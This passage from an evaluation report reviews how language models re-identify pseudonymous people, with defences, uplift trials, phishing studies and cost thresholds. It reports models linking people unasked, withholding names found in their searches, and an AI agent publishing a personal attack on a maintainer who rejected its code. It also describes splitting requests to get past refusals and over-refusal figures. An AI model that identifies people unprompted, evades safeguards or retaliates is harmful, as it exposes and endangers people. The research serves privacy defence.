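If the model names nobody, the test may have been too weak. Brännvall and colleagues recommend validating re-identification tests on cases with known outcomes and reporting the smallest risk they could detect. For these runs, that means including some people the model ought to be able to name, and reporting that zero correct names in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

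## Testing unrequested identification and safeguards

Most of the tests so far begin with a request to identify someone, so they measure a model's capability but provide little evidence of what it does unasked. Evaluators have to measure both, because a model's skill at linking records may not predict how often it does so unprompted.

### The same tables with three requests

Ko and colleagues designed their InferLink benchmark for this comparison. It uses pairs of tables that have one person in common, and each table has ten records with nine features. Five of the features appear in both tables. Three of these are broad, such as product category, and two are rarer, such as an unusual frequency of refunds, and narrow the candidates sharply. Each table also has four features of its own, which the harmless version of the task requires.

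The researchers made 20 pairs of tables for each of three kinds of clue: personal traits and habits, places and times, and a mixture of both. They tested each pair with three different requests, for 180 instances in total. They counted a link if the model identified the shared person at any point in the conversation. They then repeated the test with an instruction to protect people's anonymity. The table gives averages over the three kinds of clue, first without the instruction and then with it.

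| Request | Model | Linkage rate | Share of work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless business question | GPT-5 | 0.13, then 0.00 | 0.87, then 0.77 |
| Harmless business question | Claude 4.5 | 0.77, then 0.07 | 0.97, then 0.92 |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | GPT-5 | 0.85, then 0.00 | 0.85, then 0.79 |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | Claude 4.5 | 0.92, then 0.07 | 0.98, then 0.82 |
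| Find a particular customer | GPT-5 | 0.85, then 0.02 | 0.87, then 0.82 |
| Find a particular customer | Claude 4.5 | 0.98, then 0.03 | 0.99, then 0.45 |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 performed similarly when the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables. But when the user asked only a business question, GPT-5 linked the shared person in 8 of 60 cases and Claude 4.5 in 46, a difference that a capability test alone would not have shown. A third model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was worse at matching, but it linked people almost as often when not asked to (0.40) as when asked (0.48).

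No model refused the harmless request, so refusals don't explain GPT-5's low rate. But GPT-5 refused 5 of the 20 requests to find a particular customer from places and times, and linked 13 of the remaining 15. Counting those refusals as failed matches would understate its capability. Ko and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 refused because combining a named target with locations resembled surveillance.

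Some unrequested links may not be failures. For example, joining people's records is a natural way to find out whether customers who write reviews spend more. But with the privacy instruction, Claude 4.5 made very few links and still completed 92% of the harmless work, so most of the tasks did not require linking anyone. The completion score doesn't measure quality, though, so the answers may have become worse without lowering the score.

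With the instruction, Claude 4.5 completed less than half as much work when the user asked it to identify a particular customer. Ko and colleagues call this over-refusal, but the instruction was supposed to prevent such identifications. The drop of 5 to 10 percentage points on the harmless question is a better estimate of how much the safeguard hinders people who don't want to identify anyone. The instruction also described the test closely, including its mix of identified internal data and anonymous external data, so a general privacy policy might work less well.

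### From ten records to a real database

Tables this small make linkage easy. If a person's five shared features fit one person in 1,000, the chance that any of the other nine people in the table also fits is about 0.9%. In a table of 10,000, about ten other people would fit, and the model would have to choose among the candidates or abstain. Ko and colleagues leave such near-duplicates to future work. InferLink also doesn't measure false alarms, because every pair of tables contains a match.

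The sample is also small. With 60 cases per request, the margins of error for the harmless question run from about 65% to 86% for Claude 4.5 and from 7% to 24% for GPT-5. This is enough to show that the two models behaved differently on these tables, but not to estimate how often an office assistant identifies people in a company's real data. Reusing the same tables makes the comparison between requests fair.

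### Sensitive facts in ordinary replies

An assistant can also reveal facts about its own user. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants a stored memory of an invented user and had them answer routine messages about hotels, transport and meals. The memory included three records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes. Another model then guessed sensitive facts about the user from only the incoming message and the reply. It could infer diabetes, for example, from a reply asking a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies.

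Some guesses would be right by luck, or because of something else in the memory. The researchers therefore repeated each task without the three sensitive records and subtracted the rate of correct guesses. If the reader guessed diabetes correctly in 30% of cases with the records and 5% without them, the leak would be 25 percentage points. The researchers scored only tasks that the assistant could complete without accommodating the sensitive condition.

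When given a privacy instruction, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash stated the sensitive fact outright in fewer than 1% of cases. A model reading their replies could still infer it within three guesses in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases, respectively. These rates count a case if any of five replies gave the fact away, so the risk from a single reply is lower. A recipient who knows the user, such as a colleague, might infer more than the model reading the replies did.

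The instruction worked much less well here than in InferLink, probably because the model leaks the information in the course of helping. A model can skip a step that matches two records, but it may not detect that meeting a need reveals it. Huang and colleagues suggest asking, without mentioning medicine, whether the room has a refrigerator, which would meet the need without revealing it.

### Editing a text before publication

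People who publish interviews can't control which models readers use, but they can edit the text before publishing it. Wen and Li compared several ways of editing on 143 of the synthetic interviews in AgentDoxx. They used only interviews that at least one of 12 model configurations had solved, so accuracy without a defence is much higher than on the full set.

| Defence | Characters changed | Mean accuracy | Most successful configuration |
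|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Paraphrasing identifying passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Masking named entities, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Removing identifying passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Inserting false details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Instructing the model not to identify anyone | None | 21.6% | 58.0% |

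Masking replaces names of people, organisations and places with labels. It is standard practice for released datasets and gave the weakest protection. An interviewee's role, project and dates can fit only one person even when all names are removed. Wen and Li report that for 85.3% of the masked interviews, at least one of the 12 configurations still succeeded. The model Kimi K3 reached the same figure on its own, so either the other 11 configurations solved no interview that it missed or the true share is higher.

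Better masking software would not solve this problem. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free masking model that can run on a laptop, detects eight categories of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), the filter flagged 98% of the text labelled as personal in a large synthetic dataset and 79.5% in a dataset of medical and legal questions. Most of what it flagged in the second dataset was not labelled as personal, partly because the labels cover only details about the person asking. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), a comparison on 32 datasets, found that GPT-4o did better than the filter on medical, legal and financial text and worse on structured synthetic data.

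Even if the filter scored perfectly on those eight categories, it would leave the chemistry teacher's job, age group and choir in the text. OpenAI says the filter often preserves context that isn't strongly linked to a person, and that users should not treat it as a guarantee of anonymity.

Wen and Li used records of successful attacks to find the passages that identify people. A model read the search queries and results and marked the passages that led to each identification. The researchers then trained a small open-weight model to mark similar passages in new interviews. Removing the marked passages reduced accuracy much more than masking did, but it also changed six times as much text.

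False details worked about as well with far fewer changes. They stopped every configuration on 44 interviews, but at least one configuration still succeeded on the other 99 (69%). Sometimes a true detail remained elsewhere in the interview. Several models also detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and kept the right candidate.

The instruction produced the lowest average, but its effect depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Terra with high reasoning effort fell from 95.1% to zero, while Llama 4 Maverick rose from 42.7% to 47.6%. The instruction is the only defence in the table that an attacker can leave out, by running an open-weight model or writing their own instructions. It can therefore protect people from accidental identification on a service whose operator sets the instructions, but not from someone determined to find them.

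### Why a missing name can mislead

Wen and Li gave models a privacy instruction not to identify anyone or help others do so. In 989 of the 1,716 runs, the model named nobody, but in 37% of those runs the person's name had already appeared in its search results. One model returned an empty list after running eight searches, two of which included the right name, and receiving eight pages that named the person.

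This can happen because the model searches before it writes an answer, and an instruction may change the answer without stopping the search. The test's design probably increased the share, since most configurations had to run at least one search. The three models that could skip searching found the right name in only 26% to 33% of all their runs with the instruction.

A model can also withhold a person's name but still describe them. One answer replaced the name with a privacy notice but described the person as a biochemical engineering fellow at two named institutions, a description anyone could turn into a search query.

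Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra with high reasoning effort both scored zero with the instruction, so an evaluator who checked only for names would treat them as equally safe, although they behaved very differently. Gemini found the right name in 62% of the interviews and described the person in 99% of the answers that named nobody. GPT-5.6 Terra found the name in 18% and described the person in 6%.

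Evaluators therefore need to check both the answer and the search record. A name in the record matters because a later step may use it, or because the operator or another program may read it. The queries also go to outside companies. Gurung and colleagues studied what an eavesdropper could learn from a research assistant's searches and trained a model to reveal less through them. During training, a simulated eavesdropper read all the outside queries together, and the model lost reward for the queries that made the leak worse.

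### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

A defender can ask a model what it can infer from a text and then edit the passages that made those inferences possible, rather than masking fixed categories. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this in rounds. One model guesses the writer's attributes and explains its reasoning. Another rewrites the passages behind those guesses, for example by making them more general. The first model then tries again on the new version, and the process repeats until that model can't infer anything or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

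The researchers used 426 Reddit profiles to test rewriting comments with feedback from a simulated attacker. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original comments and 66.3% from comments masked by Microsoft's Azure service. It inferred 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting and 41.6% after five. Five rounds without the simulated attacker's feedback protected people less than two rounds with it.

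The researchers scored each text by trying to infer personal details from it, whereas older tests counted how many sensitive phrases a tool had removed. If a writer mentions being nine when the first iPhone came out and also gives their current age as 25, a tool that removes only one of these statements earns half marks on the older measure, even though the writer's age is still easy to work out.

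The remaining 41.6% overstates what the rewritten comments reveal, because some correct guesses come from stereotypes or common answers. After three rounds, GPT-4 still guessed the country correctly for 46.1% of the labels that gave only a country, but guessed the city correctly for 1.3% of the labels that gave a city. Many Reddit users are American, so guessing "United States" would often be right even for a text with no clues.

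### Making the attacker's model refuse

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* describes a defense with two stages. The first, TRACE, finds the words that most influence a model's guess and rewrites them. The second, RPS, adds a string chosen by trial and error to the end of the author's text to make a model refuse to infer anything.

With both stages, accuracy on the open-weight models fell from around 50% to below 5%, and in some cases to zero. RPS needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so the researchers could not use it against closed models. Rewriting alone reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.2% to 26.7%. The researchers got a slightly better result, 25.7%, with Staab and colleagues' method.

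A refusal doesn't stop an attacker from guessing, so the researchers also calculated a stricter score that allows a random guess after each refusal. For Llama 3.1, this raised the attacker's success from zero to 13.5%. Guessing the most common answer would probably raise it further. An attacker could also delete the added string or switch to another model, so a test should include both.

Lermen and colleagues point out that a model's refusals may also offer limited protection, because their method consists largely of ordinary tasks, such as summarising a profile. Wen and Li found that splitting an identification into harmless-looking steps could avoid refusals. On the real interviews that Anthropic published, splitting the task produced 27 of the 43 matches that passed Wen and Li's checks, compared with 42 for direct requests.

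*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, says that controls on individual steps are least effective against leaks that come from combining steps. A test of refusals should therefore include whole sequences of requests and score what the user has learned by the end.

### Measuring lost usefulness

A privacy score means little without a measure of how useful the edited text remains, because deleting every word would protect everyone. The share of characters changed is a poor measure of usefulness because replacing "chemist" with "florist" changes few letters but could ruin a study of how scientists use AI.

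Averages of automatic scores can mislead. Staab and colleagues averaged GPT-4's ratings of readability and meaning with measures of word overlap, and Azure's masking scored 0.76 out of 1. Word overlap favours masking, which leaves most words in place. When 50 people judged a separate set of synthetic texts, they gave the masked versions only 0.37 for usability in an online conversation, compared with 0.93 for the rewritten ones. However, their score for preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round of rewriting to 0.67 after three.

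The *Stop Tracking Me!* results show why defences need to be scored with the same measure. A program that compares meanings gave RPS about 98% for usefulness, while a language model gave rewriting between 79% and 92%. The program's score does not measure how a post reads with the strange string that RPS adds at the end.

For interviews, a more direct test is whether a researcher could still learn the same things from the edited text. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) paired facts about the speakers with facts about what they had said, and a model then tried to recover the pairs from the edited text. The researchers used 53 real interviews for which an earlier attack had produced a plausible identity, and ran three web-searching models on each edited version.

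| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Pairs of facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Masking named entities | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with minimal instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting (Staab and colleagues) | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Random word changes, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
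| Random word changes, weakest setting | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

The random changes follow differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy. The strongest setting tested protected everyone but left no useful text.

In AURA, the method Li and colleagues propose, a web-searching model first selects the details in an interview that could identify the speaker. The system then masks those passages, writes several possible replacements and picks the version that reveals least. When the researchers limited AURA to the eight attributes that Staab and colleagues' method covers, the two methods gave about the same protection, so most of AURA's extra privacy seems to come from choosing what to hide separately for each person. The limited version also kept 6.4 percentage points more of the paired facts than Staab and colleagues' method, with an uncertainty range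 of 0.1 to 12.7.

### Counting the wrong people named

A defence can lower accuracy by making a model abstain or by leading it to name the wrong person. Suppose a model names the right person in 60 of 100 interviews, the wrong person in 10, and nobody in 30. Two hypothetical defences each reduce the number of correct names to 30.

| | Right person | Wrong person | Nobody | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
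| No defence | 60 | 10 | 30 | 86% |
| Defence that removes clues | 30 | 10 | 60 | 75% |
| Defence that adds false clues | 30 | 40 | 30 | 43% |

Accuracy is the same for both. The false clues give the real speakers some deniability, since most of the names are now wrong, but they also connect 30 more strangers to words they never said.

Wen and Li's figures suggest this is a real concern even without false clues. Models named someone in 727 runs despite the privacy instruction. The accuracy figures imply that they named the right person in about 370 of those runs and only wrong people in the other 357 or so. GPT-4.1 Mini without search did worst, naming someone in 122 runs but the right person in only nine.

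### Attackers the defence was not built for

A defence may work well against the model used to build it but poorly against others. In Staab and colleagues' main test, GPT-4 was both the simulated attacker used to build the defence and the final attacker used to evaluate it. They also tried other final attackers, but warn that protection isn't guaranteed against a more capable model or someone with background knowledge.

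Evaluators can reserve some attacking models for the final test. Li and colleagues did this for the versions of AURA that ran on open-weight models, and used a different model to choose what to hide. The results still depended on the attacker. GPT-5.1 re-identified 26 of the 53 masked interviews and GPT-5.4-mini re-identified 40, so testing with only one of them would have produced a risk estimate of either 49% or 75%. For one version of AURA, Gemini 3 Flash identified nobody and GPT-5.4-mini identified seven people. Even for the same attacker, zero identifications in 53 interviews is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

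The reserved models should also differ from those used to build the defence. The researchers tuned the RPS string on Llama models and it worked on two other Llama models, but Qwen2.5 kept answering after an initial refusal, so they had to use another method that pushes the model towards a wrong attribute.

Evaluators should also rerun each attack on the unedited text, or they may credit a defence for attacks that would have failed anyway. They also need to repeat the test when stronger models appear, because downloaded copies of an interview, unlike a model's instructions, can't be changed.

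## Deciding when the capability is dangerous

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much harm a model's users could do. Lermen and colleagues' 67% success rate with Hacker News users is about twenty times the 3.4% that Wen and Li confirmed for the Anthropic interviews. But the interviewees probably had more to lose, because the Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their names themselves.

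### What an accuracy score leaves out

For a single attacker, a rough formula for the expected harm is

$$H = N(rh + wk),$$

where $N$ is the number of people the attacker tries to identify, $r$ is the share named correctly, and $h$ is the average harm to each of them. In a share $w$ of cases the attacker names the wrong person, who suffers an average harm of $k$. Uplift is the difference between this total with the model and the total the same attacker could reach with a search engine or a hired investigator.

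An accuracy score measures only $r$, the share of accounts whose owners are correctly named. An investigator who tries 100 accounts and names half of the owners exposes 50 people. A script that tries 100,000 accounts might name the right owner for 1% of them and the wrong person for another 0.2%. Its accuracy is one-fiftieth of the investigator's, but it exposes 1,000 people and implicates 200 bystanders.

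Nobody can reliably estimate $h$, because it depends on who the person is and what the attacker learns. A conference speaker may not be harmed when someone works out their employer, but a person who has fled a violent partner may be in danger if someone works out their town. Of the volunteers in Paleka and colleagues' study who judged the dossiers about themselves, 27% rated the potential harm from disclosure as high, according to a Russian news report on the study (Antipov, 2026, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*). The share in the population could well be higher, since people with dangerous secrets are unlikely to volunteer.

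The harm to people wrongly named should also be measured separately. Antipov reports that a close check of the dossiers on 20 volunteers found about 3% of the statements false, yet almost 97% of all respondents found at least one error. Both figures can be true because the dossiers were long, averaging about 12,800 words. If a dossier makes 100 independent claims and each has a 3% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is 95%. Some errors were comic, as when the agent mistook a Facebook page for a family's cat for the profile of the volunteer's sister. Another dossier cast unfounded doubt on someone's professional achievements, and that person could lose a job if an employer believed it.

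### The cost of a correct name

Cost largely determines how many people an attacker can try to identify. Lermen and colleagues' Hacker News trial cost $1 to $4 for each of 338 profiles and produced 226 correct names, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. Li reports that each attempt on the interviews with scientists cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. The 24 attempts produced six matches, which comes to under $2 per match, but the real figure was higher because Li repeated the searches until no new confident matches appeared.

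The calculation for Hacker News leaves out the work of building the agent. If that took $5,000 of someone's time, it would add $22 to each of the 226 identifications, but only five cents each if the attacker identified 100,000 people.

It also leaves out the cost of checking the names. The agent gave 251 names, 25 of them wrong, and an attacker could not tell which. Ten minutes of checking per name, at $20 an hour, would cost about $840, or $3.70 per correct identification. That may be more than the search itself costs. An attacker who doesn't mind harassing the wrong person can skip this expense, and the people wrongly identified would bear the consequences.

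The biggest omission is how easy the people were to identify. If an attempt costs $c$ and the agent correctly names a share $r$ of the people it tries, each correct identification costs $c/r$. The agent named a quarter of the Reddit software engineers, so at the same $1 to $4 per attempt, each correct identification costs $4 to $16. If it could name only one in 100 people in a more careful group, each would cost $100 to $400. The cost per attempt carries over between groups much better than the cost per identification.

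Even a correct average matters little to a stalker, who wants to find one person and can spend a few dollars, or a few hundred, even if the attempt will probably fail.

### Agents against professional investigators

A cost of a few dollars is alarming only if doing the same work without the model costs much more. Lermen and colleagues say their agent did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours, but they didn't time an investigator doing the task. Staab and colleagues did compare costs, but for inferring people's attributes rather than finding their names.

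In the most direct comparison, Paleka and colleagues gave professional investigators and an agent the same intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and locations. They found that the agent matched the investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. According to Antipov, three investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour, worked for about four hours per case and were asked 88 questions about seven volunteers, or between 12 and 13 per volunteer. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

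| Who answered | Cost per volunteer | Questions answered correctly | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% | $41 |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | About 55% | $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | $7.10 |

The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. Raising its budget from $16 to $70 produced about three more correct answers per volunteer. These cost nearly $19 each, more than the earlier answers but less than half of what the investigators' answers cost on average.

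The investigators in the trial could not interview witnesses or visit places, as they would in ordinary work, so the trial probably understates what they can find. But they were allowed to use AI services, so it may also understate a language model's advantage over an investigator without AI. With only seven volunteers, one unusually well-documented life could shift the percentages noticeably. The result covers profiling but not naming the owner of an anonymous account.

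### A controlled uplift trial

Measuring what an ordinary person gains from having an agent requires a randomised trial in which some people have one and others don't. Comparing the agent with investigators doesn't show this. No such trial appears to have been published for reconstruction, but trials in other fields suggest that uplift can't be safely inferred from test scores.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps for building a virus. Although models score well on biology benchmarks, only 5.2% of the people with a model completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 157 people attempted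 hacking challenges, and reports mostly insignificant uplift for complete attacks. On the easiest challenge, novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to finish than novices without it, and the difference for technical participants was five points. Both trials used models from 2025, so they don't show how much today's models add. Reconstruction may also show more uplift than laboratory work, because it needs no physical work and an agent can do the whole task.

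To test reconstruction, an evaluator could recruit volunteers who own pseudonymous accounts and consent to an attempt to name them, including some whom nobody could find from public sources. The investigators would be novices and professionals. Half of each group, chosen at random, would use a search engine and other ordinary tools, with AI summaries switched off, and the other half would use the same tools plus a model. Each investigator would have two hours per account, and would earn money for a correct name and lose some for a wrong one, to discourage guessing.

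Refusals can hide a model's uplift. In the hacking trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. Participants in Anthropic's trial on planning to acquire biological weapons used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it examined in 2025. An evaluator of reconstruction could add a third group with an unrestricted model to separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent.

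The trial doesn't have to be very large. If novices name 10% of account owners with a search engine, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, each half of the trial needs about 100 independent attempts. Attempts by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at this than others. If each participant tries five accounts and the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, each half needs $1 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ times as many attempts, which is 180 attempts by 36 people. Running both halves at two levels of skill takes 144 people, about the size of the biology and hacking trials.

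Two hours on one account would still not test scale, which is the main thing that automation changes. A model might barely help a professional with a single target but let the same person process thousands. The trial therefore needs a second task, in which each participant gets a full day and a list of 500 accounts, of which a person working by hand would get through only a few. Participants must name as many owners as possible while keeping precision above 90%.

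### From profiles to phishing

Even a large uplift in naming or profiling people is only a step towards harm. The best evidence about the next step comes from phishing, where researchers can measure, without injuring anyone, how often a fraudulent email persuades someone to click a link.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities, supposedly for research on targeted marketing. For each person in two of the study's four groups, an AI tool searched the web, wrote a profile and used it to write an email. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, covered the right person but contained little information in 8%, and described somebody else in 4%. When the researchers built four such profiles by hand, each took 23 minutes, and writing the email took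 another ten. The tool cost about four cents per email.

The fully automated emails had a 54% click rate, the same as emails written by human experts, while a lightly edited piece of ordinary spam had a 12% click rate. These figures don't isolate the effect of the profile. The experts sent everyone in their group the same message about interdisciplinary research, so their result shows how well a well-targeted general email works compared with a personal one. The spam differed from the AI emails in style and persuasiveness as well as in personal detail. Each group also had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 72%. Recipients' own explanations suggest that the profiles helped. About 40% of those who commented on the AI emails said the personal content had made them trust the message, compared with about 20% of those who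 commented on the experts' email.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but better-measured effect from a much larger experiment. About 7,700 people were sent emails as part of a university's security training. Starting from an email address, the system read the first five search results and used small models on local machines to write a profile and a message. These personalised emails drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with 3.9% for generic ones. The generic emails did equally well whether a person or a model had written them, so fluent writing alone doesn't explain the gap. At three cents an email, 1,000 personalised messages cost $30 and bring 61 more clicks than generic ones, or about 50 cents per extra click. However, only 3,310 people had public information to draw on, and they may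 be more or less likely to click than the rest.

Emails that people had personalised by hand did far better than the automated ones, at 24.2%. The models matched human experts in Heiding and colleagues' study but fell well short in this one, mainly because the experts in the earlier comparison wrote one email for a whole group, while people here wrote one for each recipient. Czybik and colleagues also found the highest click rates among people with a low to medium amount of public information, so a fuller profile didn't always produce a better attack.

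*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested that relationship by varying how much personal information a model was given. The researchers asked 180 US workers for their workplace, job, duties and a colleague's name, and had a model write phishing emails that used progressively more of these details. Each of the three steps up raised the odds that a participant would choose to click by 28%, roughly doubling them overall. But each step made the emails only 2.4 points more convincing on a scale of 0 to 100. Participants knew that every message was fake and had supplied the details themselves, so the study measures how personal detail affects judgement, not how often people fall for such emails.

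Participants also became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague. An inaccurate profile therefore tends to undermine a phishing attack, but in harassment a false accusation can do as much damage as a true one.

### Documented cases from 2025 and 2026

The evidence about stalking, exposure and intimidation consists of individual reports. *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта* (Antipov, 2026) describes what the research group Open Measures found on an anonymous far-right message board whose members organise harassment. Since October 2025, members had discussed at least three tools that connect language models to search services and databases of leaked records. The maker of one advertised it as a fully autonomous agent for doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details, usually so that others can harass them. Open Measures found finished reports on at least four private individuals,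 and mentions of the tools had spread to another forum and a chat channel.

This is the clearest case of people using language models to profile targets for abuse. It doesn't show what happened to the four people afterwards or how much the models contributed, since the leaked databases would be dangerous even with ordinary search. Users of the board warned that the models could mix people up or invent details. In a community that exists to harass people, such mistakes could easily lead to a stranger being harassed.

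Other cases involve a model and a victim but little reconstruction. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces part of a newspaper report in which a Minneapolis lawyer said that xAI's chatbot Grok had given an anonymous user detailed instructions for breaking into the lawyer's house and attacking him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a volunteer who maintains a software library recounts how an AI agent published a personalised attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's anonymous operator later called the project a social experiment. The volunteer worked under his own name, so the agent did not need to identify him.

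EPIC, a US privacy organisation, discusses a report of Grok giving out home addresses. EPIC's writer then asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four at first refused. But the question didn't name anyone, so the refusals are weak evidence of how the chatbots would respond to a request for a named person's address.

Reports about governments mostly concern what officials could do. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, for example, discusses the analysis that US law would permit, but gives no case of an agency using a model to unmask an anonymous critic. Agencies rarely disclose their methods, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened. A model may help authorities less if they can order a platform to hand over an account holder's name, and would help more if their critics use foreign platforms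 that ignore such orders.

These reports can't support an estimate of how often such harm occurs. Victims seldom learn how a stalker found them, and police files won't show that the stalker searched with a chatbot unless someone examines the stalker's devices. Organisations that support victims could start recording whether a perpetrator used a model, which would at least give a count to track over time.

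### What a demonstration proves

Because there is so little direct evidence of harm, much of the argument depends on what the experiments prove. Lermen et al. and Paleka et al. both treat their results as evidence that practical obscurity is failing, and Lermen et al. advise pseudonymous users to assume that someone can link their accounts to their real names.

Lermen and colleagues partly concede the opposing view, that demonstrations on people who disclose a lot about themselves overstate the danger to everyone else. Some practitioners are more sceptical. The OSINTion's *AI Tools in OSINT*, a guide to investigating with public sources, recommends models for sorting through forum posts but warns that they will probably fail to work out who the posters are, often without any sign of failure. The 226 correct names from Hacker News contradict the prediction that models will fail, at least for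 talkative users, though the 25 wrong names are consistent with the warning that failures can be hard to spot.

Privacy researchers had a similar argument about databases more than a decade ago. In 2011 Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Khaled El Emam, a specialist in health data, argued that removing identifiers properly was still a strong protection. That year El Emam and other colleagues reviewed the published attacks and found 14, only two of them on data de-identified to an existing standard. One of those two involved health data, and it succeeded for about 0.013% of the records. On this view, to prove that there is a danger, researchers should attack properly de-identified data, verify the matches, and divide the number of verified matches by the number of people in the dataset.

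Cavoukian made the case again in 2014 with the policy analyst Daniel Castro. Arvind Narayanan, who had helped devise the Netflix attack, and his fellow computer scientist Edward Felten replied that it made no sense to calculate a risk from such demonstrations. Researchers who have shown that an attack works have little reason to repeat it on everybody else. Calculating the risk from the two Netflix matches, for instance, would give two in 480,189, even though Narayanan and Shmatikov had compared only a few dozen outside profiles. Narayanan and Felten also objected that any calculated probability depends on assumptions about what the attacker knows. They held, as is usual in computer security, that one working attack puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the data are safe.

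The language-model experiments weaken arguments on both sides of this dispute. Agents cost so little to run that researchers can try everyone in a set, as Lermen and colleagues did with all 338 profiles, so a success rate of 67% no longer depends on when the researchers gave up. Narayanan and Felten's first objection is therefore much weaker, and it is now reasonable to ask for a rate. Cavoukian and El Emam also lose their best defence, that the successful attacks were on badly prepared data, because nobody prepares a forum post for release.

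The remaining disagreement is about whom the sample represents. The demonstrations show that a pseudonym is unsafe for someone who has written for years about an employer, a town and a hobby, but not that most pseudonymous users can be found. To support the claim that practical obscurity has ended for everyone, a study would need a sample that includes people who post little or are careful about what they reveal. The volunteers in an uplift trial would be a start, though the most careful people still wouldn't sign up.

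### Four thresholds applied to one result

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before that dispute is settled, so it has to choose what result would count as dangerous. An invented example shows how much the choice matters.

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on 1,000 pseudonymous accounts at $2 each. The agent names the right owner for 80 accounts and the wrong person for 20, and abstains on the other 900. Forty of the 1,000 accounts belong to people who have escaped abusive partners, and the agent correctly names two of them. Professional investigators, paid $72 an hour, spend four hours on each of 100 randomly drawn accounts and name 15 owners correctly.

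| Threshold | Rule | Invented result | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success on a protected group | At least one correct name | 2 of 40 | Yes |
| Cost per identification | Below $100 | $25 | Yes |
| Parity with an expert | At least the investigators' success rate | 8% against 15% | No |
| Mass scale | 1,000 correct names for at most $50,000, at 90% precision | $25,000, but at 80% precision | No |

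The rule about protected groups addresses the worst harms, but its result depends on how many people the evaluator tests. If an agent can name 1% of such people, the chance of at least one success is 33% in a sample of 40 and 98% in a sample of 400. A developer could pass by testing fewer people. The rule also doesn't account for uplift, since a patient person with a search engine would probably find somebody too.

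A limit on cost is easy to calculate and reflects the expense that made investigations rare. However, the $25 would become $250 if the accounts were ten times harder to identify, so the evaluator could change the verdict by choosing different accounts. The $100 limit also needs a justification. One option is to set it at some fraction of the investigators' cost, which was $1,920 for each of their 15 correct names.

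Parity with an expert is the most misleading of the four here, because a model can be worse than a good investigator on each account and still expose far more people. The agent names a little over half as many owners per account as the investigators do, so it counts as less capable. But the $28,800 spent on the investigators would pay for 14,400 attempts by the agent. If those accounts were equally identifiable, it would name about 1,150 people correctly and 290 wrongly.

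The mass-scale rule captures this, but the result depends on the precision required. Suppose the agent reports only its most confident answers, naming 40 owners correctly and four wrongly per 1,000 accounts. Precision is then 91%, and getting 1,000 correct names would require 25,000 accounts and cost exactly $50,000. The same agent now crosses the threshold, so an evaluator using this rule has to try every confidence setting before declaring a model safe.

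Of the four, mass scale is closest to the formula for harm, because it includes the number of people, the wrong names and the cost. But a model that was useless on most accounts and good at finding people in hiding would still not count as dangerous under it. A developer could add a limit for protected groups that is based on uplift instead of any success. For example, the limit could be naming five percentage points more of them than novices do with a search engine. A sample of 40 people is too small for that test, because two successes out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%.

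## What current evaluations cover

To apply a limit like this, a developer would have to know how many people its model can identify. AI companies test how their models handle surveillance before releasing them, but most of the scores they publish measure whether a model agrees to help, not how useful its help would be.
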